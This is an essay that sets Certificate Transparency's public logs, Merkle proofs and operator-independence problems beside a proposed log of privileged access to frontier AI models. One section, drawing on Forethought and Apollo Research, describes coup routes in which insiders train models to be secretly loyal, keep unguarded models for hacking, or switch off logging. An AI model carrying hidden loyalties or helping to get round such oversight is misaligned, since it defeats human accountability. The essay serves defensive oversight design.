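# AI access logs run by the developer they are meant to check

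## How Certificate Transparency works and what an AI access log would record

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A certificate authority (CA) is a firm that signs these certificates, each of which binds a website's name to a cryptographic key. Anyone can read the logs, so a website's owner can find out when someone has issued a certificate in its name without permission. CT grew out of break-ins at CAs in 2011, above all the one at DigiNotar in the Netherlands. An access log for a frontier AI model would similarly record who used the model with privileges that ordinary users lack, when, and under what authority.

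### Why nobody saw the DigiNotar certificates

When a browser connects to Google, it checks that a certificate authority (CA) on its trusted list has signed the server's certificate. In 2011 any CA on the list could sign a certificate for any domain name, so a break-in at a small Dutch CA exposed Google users in Iran.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, gives a timeline of the attack. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It had missed at least one, which was valid for every Google subdomain, and somebody was using it to pose as Google. According to the SANS Internet Storm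 Center, a security news service, browsers were checking that certificate against DigiNotar's revocation service from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but warned that this was a very rough guide to the number of people. The attack came to light on 28 August, when someone posted the certificate's contents publicly.

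Google could not have found the certificate earlier, because there was no public list of the certificates CAs had signed. The signature that users' browsers checked was genuine. DigiNotar kept logs, but generally on the CA servers themselves, where the intruder had full administrative rights and had deleted or altered database records. Suspicious entries in those logs were therefore only weak evidence that something had happened, and a lack of such entries did not show that nothing had. The investigators found 531 false certificates, including some for Microsoft, the CIA, MI6 and Skype, SecurityWeek reported. They did not think the list was complete, because several CA servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records.

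Outside audits had not helped either. *Operation Black Tulip*, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mentions that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against the European standard for CAs. A yearly check is unlikely to catch an intrusion that begins and ends within one summer. Since nobody could say which certificates were false, the only safe option was to distrust all of DigiNotar's certificates. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

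### One certificate's route through the logs

Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, started work on a remedy the same year. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in 2013.

Suppose the owner of example.org wants a certificate. She generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to a CA with her request. The CA checks that she controls the domain, for instance by asking her to place a random value in its DNS records. The finished certificate has to carry evidence that it was logged, but a log can't provide that evidence until it has something to record. The project's own guide, Certificate Transparency, describes this as a deadlock. To get around it, the CA produces a precertificate, which has everything the certificate will have plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it.

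The CA sends the precertificate to two or more logs. Each log operator (the party that runs an append-only log and signs statements about its contents) immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. An SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, called the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours. The delay gives an operator time to repair a fault before browser vendors remove its log from their approved lists. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.

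When a visitor connects to example.org, the server presents the certificate with its SCTs. Chrome and Safari require at least two SCTs, with the exact number depending on how long the certificate lasts, and the browser vendors also have rules about who may run the logs. A CA that wants its certificates to work in those browsers therefore has to submit them to logs.

The log operator adds the entry within the day, and monitors can then find it. Monitors read logs to look for entries that should not exist. Some are companies that sell the service, but anyone with the skills can run one. If the owner of example.org subscribes to a monitor and is told about a certificate she never ordered, she can demand that the CA revoke the certificate.

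Under this system, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's fraudulent Google certificate if it had no SCTs. If the intruder had logged it to get SCTs, a monitor watching Google's names could have found it within about a day. Without this system, the certificate worked for at least 25 days.

CT exposes misissued certificates but does not prevent CAs from issuing them. A log operator checks that a submitted certificate leads back to a CA it recognises, but cannot tell whether the domain's owner requested it. DigiNotar's false certificates carried genuine signatures, so they would have received SCTs like any others. They would have worked during the merge delay and afterwards until someone noticed them and got them revoked. The owner of a small site who does not subscribe to a monitor might never learn of a false certificate for that site.

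### The Merkle tree and its two proofs

Whoever runs a log's server could still edit the log. CT makes edits detectable by arranging the entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash function H turns any document into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint.

Take a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D:

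```
              root = H(h_AB, h_CD)
              /                  \
   h_AB = H(h_A, h_B)     h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)
      /        \             /        \
    h_A        h_B         h_C        h_D
     |          |           |          |
     A          B           C          D
```

The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. It signs the root and publishes it as a signed tree head. Changing any certificate in the log changes the root.

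An inclusion proof shows that a given certificate is in the tree. Someone who holds C and the signed root asks the operator for two values, h_D and h_AB. She hashes C to get h_C, combines it with h_D to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, C is in the log, and she has checked this without seeing A, B or D. Each doubling of the log adds one value to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about thirty values.

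A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root, h_AB, when the log held A and B. The log now has four entries and a new signed root, and the operator supplies h_CD. The monitor combines its saved h_AB with h_CD and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had replaced B in the meantime, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find a value to supply that made the result match. The method also works when the old log does not fill exactly half of the tree. If the monitor saved the root when the log held three entries, the operator supplies h_AB, h_C and h_D, and the monitor rebuilds both the old root, H(h_AB, h_C), and the new one.

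Both proofs cover only entries that reached the tree, so neither can show that the log contains everything it should. For certificates, much of that assurance comes from browsers requiring SCTs.

### What an AI access log would hold

Privileged access is the use of a model, its weights or its settings beyond what customers get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the phrase more narrowly, for access inside a company before a model's public release. The wider sense is more useful for a log, because an employee can also switch off the safeguards on a model that is already public.

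The clearest case is a model without safeguards, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Companies experiment with these models, which Stix and colleagues call helpful-only, but never release them to the public. Another case is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A person who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer records nothing.

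Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves, is harder to track because staff do it constantly in ordinary research. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, points out that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that acts against the developer's stated rules. Stix and colleagues add that derivative versions of a model can circulate inside a company without proper checks. A log should also cover changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's request. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who can set the prompt at will and tells the model always to act in that employee's own interest.

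The log should also record large allocations of computing power, even when the model itself is unchanged, because someone directing a million copies of it can do far more than someone with a single chat window.

No single format follows from all this, but some fields are hard to do without:

- the user, and if the user is an AI agent, the person it was working for
- the start and end time
- the exact version of the model, identified by a hash of its weights
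- the privilege (safeguards off, weights copied, prompt changed and so on)
- the person who approved it and the stated purpose
- the amount of computing power
- a hash of the session's transcript

A hypothetical entry might record that an engineer ran the spring model with refusals off from 14:10 to 20:05 on 512 chips, to test a biology filter, with the approval of the head of safety testing. The log would include only a hash of the transcript, because transcripts are full of trade secrets and sometimes contain dangerous information. The developer can then keep the transcript private, and an investigator who obtains it later can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it since. Forethought proposes a similar compromise for information about internal use in general, with fuller versions for trusted outsiders and redacted ones for the public.

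A CT log contains certificates or their near-copies, called precertificates, whereas an access log contains descriptions of events, which a person or a piece of software has to write.

### Why people who fear a coup want one

Forethought points out that coups have always needed soldiers and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a would-be ruler needs far fewer allies. Two of the routes to power that Forethought describes depend on privileged access at an AI developer. In one, an executive has the company's AI systems train their successors to be secretly loyal to him, and the military ends up using those successors. In the other, a few people keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. As Forethought says, both routes assume AI systems well beyond those of 2025.

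Training a model to refuse such requests is not enough, partly because much of the preparation looks innocent. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people also search for security holes in order to patch them. The pattern may only become visible when someone later reviews a log of many sessions and compares them with the user's assigned job. Forethought also suggests that staff should reach unguarded models only through interfaces that record what they do, or with the permission of several people.

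A leader bent on taking power could switch the logging off, and Forethought concedes that many of its safeguards could be removed in the same way. It replies that removing an established safeguard has drawbacks for the leader, that others may resist, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if a clear opportunity arose. This seems right about opportunists, but for a determined leader it depends on whether anyone in a position to resist would notice that the logging had stopped.

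*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model reduces the number of people needed for targeted political disruption. But it also predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open models, will have comparable abilities. Once anyone can download such a model, a record of who used one developer's models covers only part of the danger.

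### What AI companies log today

Steven Adler (2025), in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, reviewed public materials and worried that companies' use of their own models was largely unmonitored. He asked them, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything alarming. His evidence was mostly a lack of public information about monitoring, and a company can keep logs without telling anyone. Stix and colleagues found a similar lack of information when they tried to learn who inside the companies gets access to what.

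Some of that changed in early 2026, when four large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. They shared it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The terms were lenient, since a company could redact what it had shared, or drop out silently before approving any of it for publication. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report was also about AI agents that act without permission, which is a different problem from an executive misusing a model.

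Anthropic has made the most specific public commitment, in the 19 October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It has begun to sign all its internal token traffic, the text fragments going into and out of its models, and reports that this has caught one harmless glitch. The planned records would be close to an access log in content, but they would be internal to the company.

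No AI developer appears to publish an access log of the kind described here. The companies have not said whether they do, so this conclusion rests on the lack of any sign of one.

CT divides its work among different parties. CAs issue certificates, log operators record them, monitors and domain owners check them, and browser vendors reject certificates that lack SCTs. With an internal access log, the developer's staff use the model, the developer's systems write the entries, the developer's analysts read them, and the developer's managers decide what to do about them. The suspect, meaning the person or organisation whose possible wrongdoing the log is meant to reveal, may be one of those managers or the company itself. The developer also owns the servers, so it can reach the logs without having to break in as DigiNotar's intruder did.

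## How independent the parties in Certificate Transparency are

Some companies play more than one role in CT. Five of the eight organisations whose logs Chrome accepts are also CAs. Google is a CA, a log operator, a browser vendor and the owner of some of the busiest websites in the world. CT is therefore more like an AI developer keeping its own access log than a diagram of the roles would suggest. It has still caught serious offenders, so it is worth working out which of the separations between parties mattered.

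Two organisations can be independent in one way and not in another. Ownership is the most obvious link, because if one company owns both a CA and a log, the same executives can give orders to both. Companies with different owners can still be financially dependent, and an operator that relies on a CA's fees or donations may hesitate to report it. One organisation can also have technical control over another, meaning it can stop or change the other's systems, for instance by holding its signing keys, hosting its servers or writing its software. Jurisdiction matters because the same government can give the same secret order to two otherwise independent companies.

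Chrome tests only whether log operators are separately owned, and it does so loosely. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator that applies to Chrome declares by applying that it is organisationally independent of the existing operators, and it must tell Google if that changes. When Chrome checks a certificate, it treats two operators as distinct if they have separate entries in a file called log_list.json, according to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. Chrome does not check their funding, hosting or country.

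### Who runs the logs

A slide in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, by a Chrome engineer (Acer, 2025), lists the eight operators. Each log takes only certificates that expire within a fixed period, so operators have to keep applying with new logs. All eight applied with logs for certificates that expire in 2027. Those logs appear in *Call for 2027 Log Shards*, a thread started by another member of the Chrome team (DeBlasio, 2025).

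| Operator | Home country | Also a CA? | Also a browser vendor? | Logs for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | United States | No | No | Nimbus |
| DigiCert | United States | Yes | No | Sphinx, Wyvern |
| Geomys | Italy | No | No | Tuscolo |
| Google | United States | Yes | Yes | Argon, Xenon |
| IPng Networks | Switzerland | No | No | Gouda, Halloumi |
| Let's Encrypt | United States | Yes | No | Sycamore, Willow |
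| Sectigo | United States | Yes | No | Elephant, Tiger |
| TrustAsia | China | Yes | No | HETU |

Two of the countries in the table need a qualification. Sectigo has its head office in the United States but issues certificates through a British company. Geomys is the small firm of the Italian programmer Filippo Valsorda, so the table lists it under Italy.

Apple keeps a separate list of logs, and in November 2025 it was about to accept 2027 logs from seven of the eight operators. DigiCert's were missing, although a participant in DeBlasio's thread wrote that DigiCert had applied on 3 September. Bailey Basile of Apple replied that no new list could reach devices before January, and complained about having to beg operators for their new logs every autumn.

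Five of the operators are CAs, so a CA can often submit a certificate to its own log, as DigiCert and Sectigo do. Chrome's rule allows this but also requires an SCT from a second operator, so at least one of the logs is run by someone other than the CA.

It is harder to tell how much the operators' funding compromises their independence. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, invites sponsorship and donations on its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, and Google has long been one of its sponsors. None of the operators seems to depend on fees from the CAs whose certificates it records. An operator that is itself a CA competes with the other CAs, which gives it some reason to report their mistakes.

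The technical ties are closer than the table shows. In *Improving Sectigo's RFC6962 logs and introducing CF_CTile* (2025), Rob Stradling of Sectigo told other operators that Sectigo's logs now ran behind Cloudflare, which runs a competing log. A Cloudflare outage could therefore make both companies' logs unreachable, though Cloudflare can't forge Sectigo's signatures. Three people run IPng Networks, which uses two log programs. One is Valsorda's Sunlight, whose development Let's Encrypt sponsored, and the other is TesseraCT, from a team at Google. IPng retired one log because of a bug in TesseraCT, according to its page *Certificate Transparency*.

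Google worried about shared software for a while. When Chrome first accepted logs built to a newer specification, it still required one SCT from a log of the older type. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Discussion* that the new programs had received little testing and that several of those logs might fail at the same time. Chrome's current policy no longer includes that requirement.

In practice, CT has the least separation in jurisdiction. Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) shows which logs each large CA was using. DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, Sectigo used one of its own and one of Google's, and GoDaddy used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare. All of these operators are headquartered in the United States, so one American court could have authority over every log used for a typical certificate from these three CAs. Only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates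 evenly over the available logs, including the Italian and Swiss ones.

### Google's many roles

Google runs a browser that rejects certificates, logs that record them, and a CA, Google Trust Services, that issues them. As a website owner, it also has an unusually strong interest in finding false certificates, since attackers would obviously want one for google.com. The Chrome team decides which logs Chrome accepts and tests them continually, and Google reserves the right to remove any log for any reason.

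Firefox and Edge also depend on these decisions because they use Chrome's list of logs. The four browsers therefore share two lists. In *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025), Ben Wilson of Mozilla directs log operators to Google's application process, though Mozilla keeps the right to disqualify a log itself. Mozilla had to ask for permission to use the list, because Google requires the Chrome team's written agreement before other applications can enforce CT with it.

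In January 2026, Google announced that it would add no more logs to the copy of Chrome's log list that it serves to applications using the list without permission (DeBlasio, 2026, *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*). The real logs on that copy would close one by one. To keep the applications from breaking, Google added two "mimics", signing keys whose private halves it publishes. Anyone can produce an SCT with such a key, so an application that accepts these SCTs keeps working, but they don't show that anybody logged the certificate. Google made the change because applications that break when the list changes make it harder to respond quickly to a faulty log. Still, the change shows how much one company can decide about other people's software.

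Google will also have a large say in what comes next. It is preparing a new type of certificate that quantum computers should not be able to forge, and plans to invite existing CT log operators to help launch it in early 2027 (Google, 2026). Only operators that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026 can qualify.

Google keeps its CA and its Chrome team somewhat separate. In March 2026 Gurleen Grewal of Google Trust Services wrote in DeBlasio's thread that the two "operate independently and are organizationally far apart within Google". That may well describe their daily work, but both teams answer to the same executives, who could overrule the arrangement. It therefore falls short of role separation, in which acting, recording and checking belong to parties that do not answer to one another.

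Companies outside Google limit it more firmly. Suppose Google Trust Services issued a false certificate for a bank and Google's own logs agreed to hide it. Chrome would still require an SCT from another operator, such as Sectigo, whose log would then show the certificate to every monitor. Google could remove that requirement from Chrome, which it develops, but not from Safari. Apple tests logs itself and can reject or retire any of them at its discretion.

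Apple's list affects which certificates work. In December 2025 Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all of the major browsers would reject (*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, 2025). Many of the certificates relied on DigiCert's 2027 logs, which Chrome accepted and Apple did not. A reader told Ayer that a relative's business website was causing security warnings in Safari for that reason. Nobody had done anything dishonest, but the case shows that Google's approval does not make a certificate work everywhere.

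Ayer also found that Google's 2027 logs had reached Chrome's list 40 days late because someone had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. The finding shows that outsiders can examine how the Chrome team treats Google's logs, which go through a public tracker like everyone else's, but a clerical error proves little about whether the team is impartial.

Outsiders have been just as useful in checking the other operators. On 30 July 2025 a fault left gaps in a new log that Cloudflare had submitted for acceptance. Cloudflare's monitor recorded an error within the hour but did not alert anyone. Ayer noticed the gaps, the Chrome team passed on the report, and Cloudflare withdrew its application the next day. Luke Valenta of Cloudflare published the timeline, including the missed alert, in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (2025). SSLMate reads every log that Apple or Chrome accepts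 and reports faults to both.

### From one Google log to two operators

Chrome's policy gave Google an even stronger position for the first seven years it was enforced. From 2015 it required Extended Validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the applicant's legal identity, to appear in at least one log run by Google and one run by someone else. Korzhitskii and Carlsson trace the requirement's growth in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020). In July 2018 Chrome began requiring logging for every certificate issued after April of that year. No certificate could then satisfy Chrome without a signature from a Google log, so Google, as both log operator and browser vendor, had something close to a veto over which certificates CAs could usefully issue.

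Chrome required one of the logs to be Google's because few other organisations ran logs in the early years, and Google wanted stability while it learned how logs behaved in practice. The requirement also guarded against collusion. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, pointed out that several operators could agree to sign SCTs for a certificate and then never publish it. If one of the logs always belonged to Google, other operators could not hide a certificate without its help. In Ristić's view, however, the requirement made Google's logs a single point of failure.

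By October 2020, Apple was considering a different rule. *Apple Root Program* (2020), Clint Wilson's slides for an industry meeting, listed a requirement for diversity among log operators. Google followed in February 2022. Certificates issued from 15 April of that year no longer needed an SCT from a Google log, but they needed SCTs from at least two different operators.

Devon O'Brien of the Chrome team explained the policy change in *Chrome CT Policy Update* (2022). Logs had become more reliable, and Google had begun SCT auditing, in which it checks whether logs contain the certificates that browsers encounter. O'Brien still wanted more than one operator, for "resilience against log operator-wide incidents" and in case a company decided to stop running logs. Requiring two operators also makes it harder to hide a certificate, since both would have to take part, but O'Brien did not base the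 rule on that.

Chrome's current rule requires two SCTs from different logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and three for longer-lived ones. At least two of the SCTs must come from different operators, and at least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts at the time of the check. A certificate with three SCTs can therefore have two from the same operator. Mozilla also asks for two or three SCTs, with the same 180-day cutoff.

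CAs have been slow to use the freedom this gave them. In April 2026, four years after the change, Valsorda found that most large CAs still relied heavily on Google's logs. An engineer at Google Trust Services replied that it had not yet updated its submission software to reflect the end of the old rule. Sectigo's Stradling said his company used a fixed list of logs that staff adjusted by hand, usually when a log was down or performing poorly.

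A DigiCert certificate typically carries SCTs from DigiCert and Google, and a Sectigo certificate from Sectigo and Google. In each case, Google's log is the only record independent of the CA that the browser can rely on. Although eight operators are available, the arrangement for these two CAs, which are among the largest, still looks much like the one-Google-log rule.

### Symantec, WoSign and StartCom

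Three CAs with logs of their own also committed serious violations. The most important was Symantec, then one of the largest CAs in the world. On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an Extended Validation certificate, so Chrome's new rule applied. Google found the entry in two logs, one of its own and one run by DigiCert, and did not need Symantec's log to expose it.

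Symantec described the precertificate as a product test and at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's staff quickly found more by searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

In January 2017 Ayer, who worked for neither Google nor Symantec, reported another batch of improper certificates. After a long public argument, Google and Mozilla decided to withdraw trust from Symantec's existing certificates in stages, and Chrome completed the process in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

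The second affair began in August 2016, when GitHub told Google that the Chinese CA WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission, to an applicant who controlled only a subdomain. Mozilla then investigated WoSign on a public mailing list that anyone could join. It found that WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, and had not told Mozilla, as it should have. Mozilla stopped trusting certificates that either company issued after 21 October 2016, and Apple and Google imposed similar penalties.

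WoSign's hidden purchase of StartCom shows a weakness in counting operators by their entries in a list. Each company ran a log. Under today's rule, two such logs with separate entries could supply the two "distinct" SCTs for a certificate even though one owner controlled both. Chrome relies on operators to report changes in ownership, and WoSign had failed to report this one to Mozilla.

A log is also of little use to a CA that browser vendors no longer trust. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found the log of WoSign (since renamed WoTrus) in October 2019. The log accepted certificates from only nine root CAs, none of which Mozilla or Microsoft trusted, and neither Google nor Apple listed it. Both companies had listed a log that belonged to CNNIC, another Chinese CA, but later removed it. Browser vendors also act against larger operators. After DigiCert announced in 2020 that an intruder might have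 obtained the signing key of one of its logs, Apple retired that log.

In both the Symantec and WoSign cases, the people who found the misissuance were domain owners looking after their own names or outsiders such as Ayer, and they had no reason to protect the CA. The companies that imposed the penalties controlled browsers, and a CA cannot sell certificates that browsers reject. Independent logs helped the Symantec investigation greatly, because Symantec could not remove the google.com entry from Google's log or DigiCert's. They mattered less in the WoSign case, which started with GitHub's complaint.

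The separation between CAs and browser vendors mattered most, and in CT most CAs are well separated from the vendors. Logging depends on this separation, since for years CAs logged certificates mainly because of the browsers' SCT rules. Google has since gone further and made logging a condition of a CA's inclusion in Chrome, with a deadline of 15 June 2026 according to DigiCert.

Google Trust Services is the exception. If it misissued certificates on Symantec's scale, the Chrome team would have to decide whether to punish another part of its own company. Apple and Mozilla could still stop trusting its certificates without Google's agreement, and website owners would have little use for certificates that failed on every iPhone.

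## What can be proved when the log operator is dishonest

Symantec's false google.com certificate came to light because the operators of two logs had published it. A dishonest operator could have hidden it by omission or equivocation. Omission means signing an SCT for a certificate, so that browsers accept it, but never adding the certificate to the log. Equivocation means keeping two versions of the log, one with the certificate and one without, and showing them to different readers.

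Merkle tree proofs do not rule out equivocation, where the operator shows different people different versions of the log, or omission, where it leaves an entry out. Both versions of an equivocating operator's log can be valid Merkle trees that only grow, so a monitor that compares today's log with the one it saw yesterday will find nothing wrong. The contradiction appears only if somebody collects signed roots from both versions and asks for a consistency proof between them, which the operator can't supply. An omission leaves a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) with no matching log entry after the merge delay. But that SCT is in a certificate sent to the victims' browsers, so monitors, which look only at the logs, don't see it.

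A browser could check for itself that each certificate it meets is in the log by requesting an inclusion proof. These requests would reveal to the log operator which websites each user visits, and they would take time. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found that none of the major browsers made this check.

### A log operator that nobody trusts

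Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) developed the kind of growing Merkle tree that CT logs use. Classic designs for secure logs had assumed that the machine keeping the log could be trusted until an attacker took it over, and they protected only the entries made before then. Such designs would suit a break-in like the one at DigiNotar, but they offer no protection against an operator that was dishonest from the start. Crosby and Wallach wanted a log that would work against that kind of operator too.

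In this system, clients send events to the log operator, which adds them to the tree and signs a new root each time. Auditors then demand proofs from the operator. Suppose the log holds A, B and C, and a client adds D and receives a signed root that covers all four. To remove D, the operator later goes back to the three-entry log and adds E and F. Someone who has seen only the new branch won't notice the change. But an auditor who has the root that covered D can ask for a consistency proof between that root and the latest one, and no such proof exists.

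For this reason, clients must pass every signed root on to auditors immediately. After that, even if a client conspires with the operator, they can't remove D without risking discovery.

Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Every signed root must also have some chance of being audited, because an operator that knows nobody will check a root can freely tamper with the entries under it. In a log of 80 million events, the proof that one of them is present takes only about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for an older design. Crosby and Wallach imagine accounting firms running such audits on their corporate customers' logs.

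They also assume that clients follow the rules when they submit events. Their paper mentions insiders who may want to "perform unlogged activities", but the proofs cover only events that somebody submitted. If nobody submits an event, an auditor has no signed root to ask about. For certificates, CT fills this gap from outside the log, because browsers reject certificates without SCTs.

### Who gets the blame

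Chase and Meiklejohn (2016) began the formal study of such systems in *Transparency Overlays and Applications*. They defined a transparency overlay, a logging layer that can be added to any other system, and applied it to CT and to Bitcoin. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency logs, summarises what they proved about CT's log. An operator can't show different versions to different parties without being caught. If it promises to include an entry and doesn't, there is evidence against it, and nobody can produce such evidence against an honest operator.

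The result about different versions depends on an auditor and a monitor comparing what they have seen. If the operator controls one of them, or can stop them from communicating, it can keep the discrepancy hidden. *Secure logging schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther et al., 2016) reaches similar conclusions. It considers operators that show different views of a log and monitors that try to frame an honest operator, and its proofs rely mainly on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash.

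These results concern the log operator, but a website's owner also wants to know which CA issued the false certificate. Wrótniak, Leibowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Provable Security for PKI Schemes*, cover CAs as well. They define accountability through a game that the attacker wins if a false certificate is accepted and no corrupt CA can be held responsible for it. They prove that CT prevents this under stated assumptions. For a version of CT with auditing, they also show that if a log omits a certificate it promised to include, the operator responsible can be identified. That proof assumes that the certificate somehow reaches a monitor that has a copy of every log.

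Treitz and Künnemann object that the game guarantees at most that somebody responsible gets named. Others who took part might go unnamed, and the definition does not rule out blaming an innocent party. In their own stricter definition, a system provides accountability for a property if it can trace every violation to all the parties that caused it by breaking the rules, and to nobody else. If the system blames nobody, there must have been no violation.

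The most important property here is authenticity, which means that whenever a browser accepts a certificate, the certificate authority (CA) had checked that its contents were true. A dishonest CA can always violate authenticity by signing a false certificate. Certificate Transparency (CT) can offer accountability for authenticity, meaning that the false certificate can be traced to the CA that signed it.

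Even this takes some care, because the CAs on a browser's trusted list, called root CAs, usually authorise intermediate CAs to sign websites' certificates for them. Root CAs must list their intermediates in a public database. When an intermediate signs a false certificate, Treitz and Künnemann blame the intermediate if it is listed, and the root CA that secretly authorised it if it is not. When two parties commit separate violations, the system must name each separately, but when an attack needed both parties, it gives a single verdict against the pair.

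To see which parties have to be honest, Treitz and Künnemann modelled CT in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. In their model, the attacker controls the network and can take over any CA, log operator or monitor that they have not declared honest. They first considered certificates without CT, where false certificates can be traced if a trusted outsider checks them, for instance by phoning the website's owner to compare keys. Nobody could do that for every visit to every website, so the researchers added logs and monitors, and then three more mechanisms.

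| Mechanism | Who must be honest to trace a false certificate to its CA | Who must be honest to expose a log operator that hides entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | The monitor and the log operators | Cannot be done |
| SCT auditing | The monitor | The monitor |
| Gossip about log states | The monitor and the log operators | The monitor |
| SCT auditing with monitor receipts | Neither the monitor nor the log operators | The monitor |

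### How a log hides a certificate from a monitor

With an honest monitor and honest log operators, plain CT provides accountability for authenticity. The monitor finds the false certificate in the log, and the certificate has the CA's signature on it. If only the monitor is honest, Tamarin finds an attack. Applied to example.org, it goes like this:

1. A dishonest CA creates a certificate for example.org that contains the attacker's key.
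2. Two dishonest log operators sign SCTs for it, and the CA puts the SCTs into the certificate.
3. A victim's browser checks the CA's signature and the two SCTs. All of them are genuine, so the browser accepts the certificate.
4. After the merge delay, the monitor that works for example.org downloads both logs. The operators show it versions that don't contain the certificate.
5. The monitor checks that each log has only grown since its last visit, which is true of the versions it sees, and raises no alarm.

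A violation has occurred and nobody gets the blame, even though the monitor did everything Certificate Transparency (CT) requires. The only evidence went to the victim's browser, which had no reason to treat that certificate differently from any other.

The attack fails if either operator is honest, because the certificate will then appear in that operator's log. But a monitor that reads only some of the accepted logs could miss the entry.

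From this, Treitz and Künnemann work out how many honest operators CT needs. Suppose browsers accept logs from N operators and require SCTs from n different ones. A dishonest CA can choose which logs to use, so it needs to find n dishonest operators among the N. To be sure that it can't, there must be at most n − 1 dishonest operators, which leaves

honest operators needed = N − (n − 1).

Treitz and Künnemann counted eight trusted operators in Safari, so with two SCTs, seven (8 − 1) have to be honest. In Chrome they counted seven operators, one fewer than on Acer's slide, so six have to be honest. So many have to be honest because the attacker picks the logs. Adding operators makes the condition harder to meet, since with twenty operators and two SCTs, nineteen would have to be honest. Requiring more SCTs makes it easier. If every certificate needed an SCT from all eight operators, one honest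 operator would be enough, but a fault at any of the eight would then stop CAs from issuing certificates.

When N and n are both 1, the formula gives 1, so the single operator has to be honest, as with an access log that only the developer keeps.

The condition is stricter than it has to be in practice, because two dishonest operators are a danger only if they cooperate on the same certificate. Treitz and Künnemann acknowledge this and say it would be enough for the operators not to collude. But the major browsers accept almost the same set of logs, so two operators that do collude can fool nearly everyone.

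### Checking the certificates that browsers receive

Google introduced SCT auditing to deal with omissions. If Chrome users opt in, their browsers send a random selection of the certificates they encounter, along with the SCTs, to a monitor that Google runs. The monitor checks whether the logs contain those certificates.

In step 4 of the attack, the operators could hide the certificate because the monitor had no other way of getting it. With auditing, the victim's browser sends it to the monitor. The monitor can then use the signature to trace the false certificate to the CA, even if every log operator is dishonest. The SCT also shows that the operator promised to include the certificate, so if it isn't in the log after the merge delay, the monitor can blame the operator. Treitz and Künnemann prove both results assuming that the monitor is honest. A dishonest monitor can receive the false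 certificate and do nothing.

For the first result, whoever runs the monitor also needs to know which certificates are false. A company that monitors its own domain knows which certificates it ordered, but Google monitors certificates for websites all over the world and doesn't know this for most of them. Its monitor can still check whether a certificate is missing from a log, so in practice auditing looks better suited to catching dishonest log operators than dishonest CAs. The proof of the second result assumes that some client has already confirmed that the certificate was in the log, which browsers don't normally do.

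According to the public design document for Chrome's auditing, an alert will follow if Google detects a misbehaving log, but the details are in an internal Google document. When Google's monitor audits Google's own logs, the theorem holds only if we trust the same company whose possible misconduct is being checked. Moving the audits elsewhere would be difficult because the auditor must handle very many reports and learns part of the participants' browsing history. Treitz and Künnemann consider this tendency towards a single auditor a policy problem that deserves more work.

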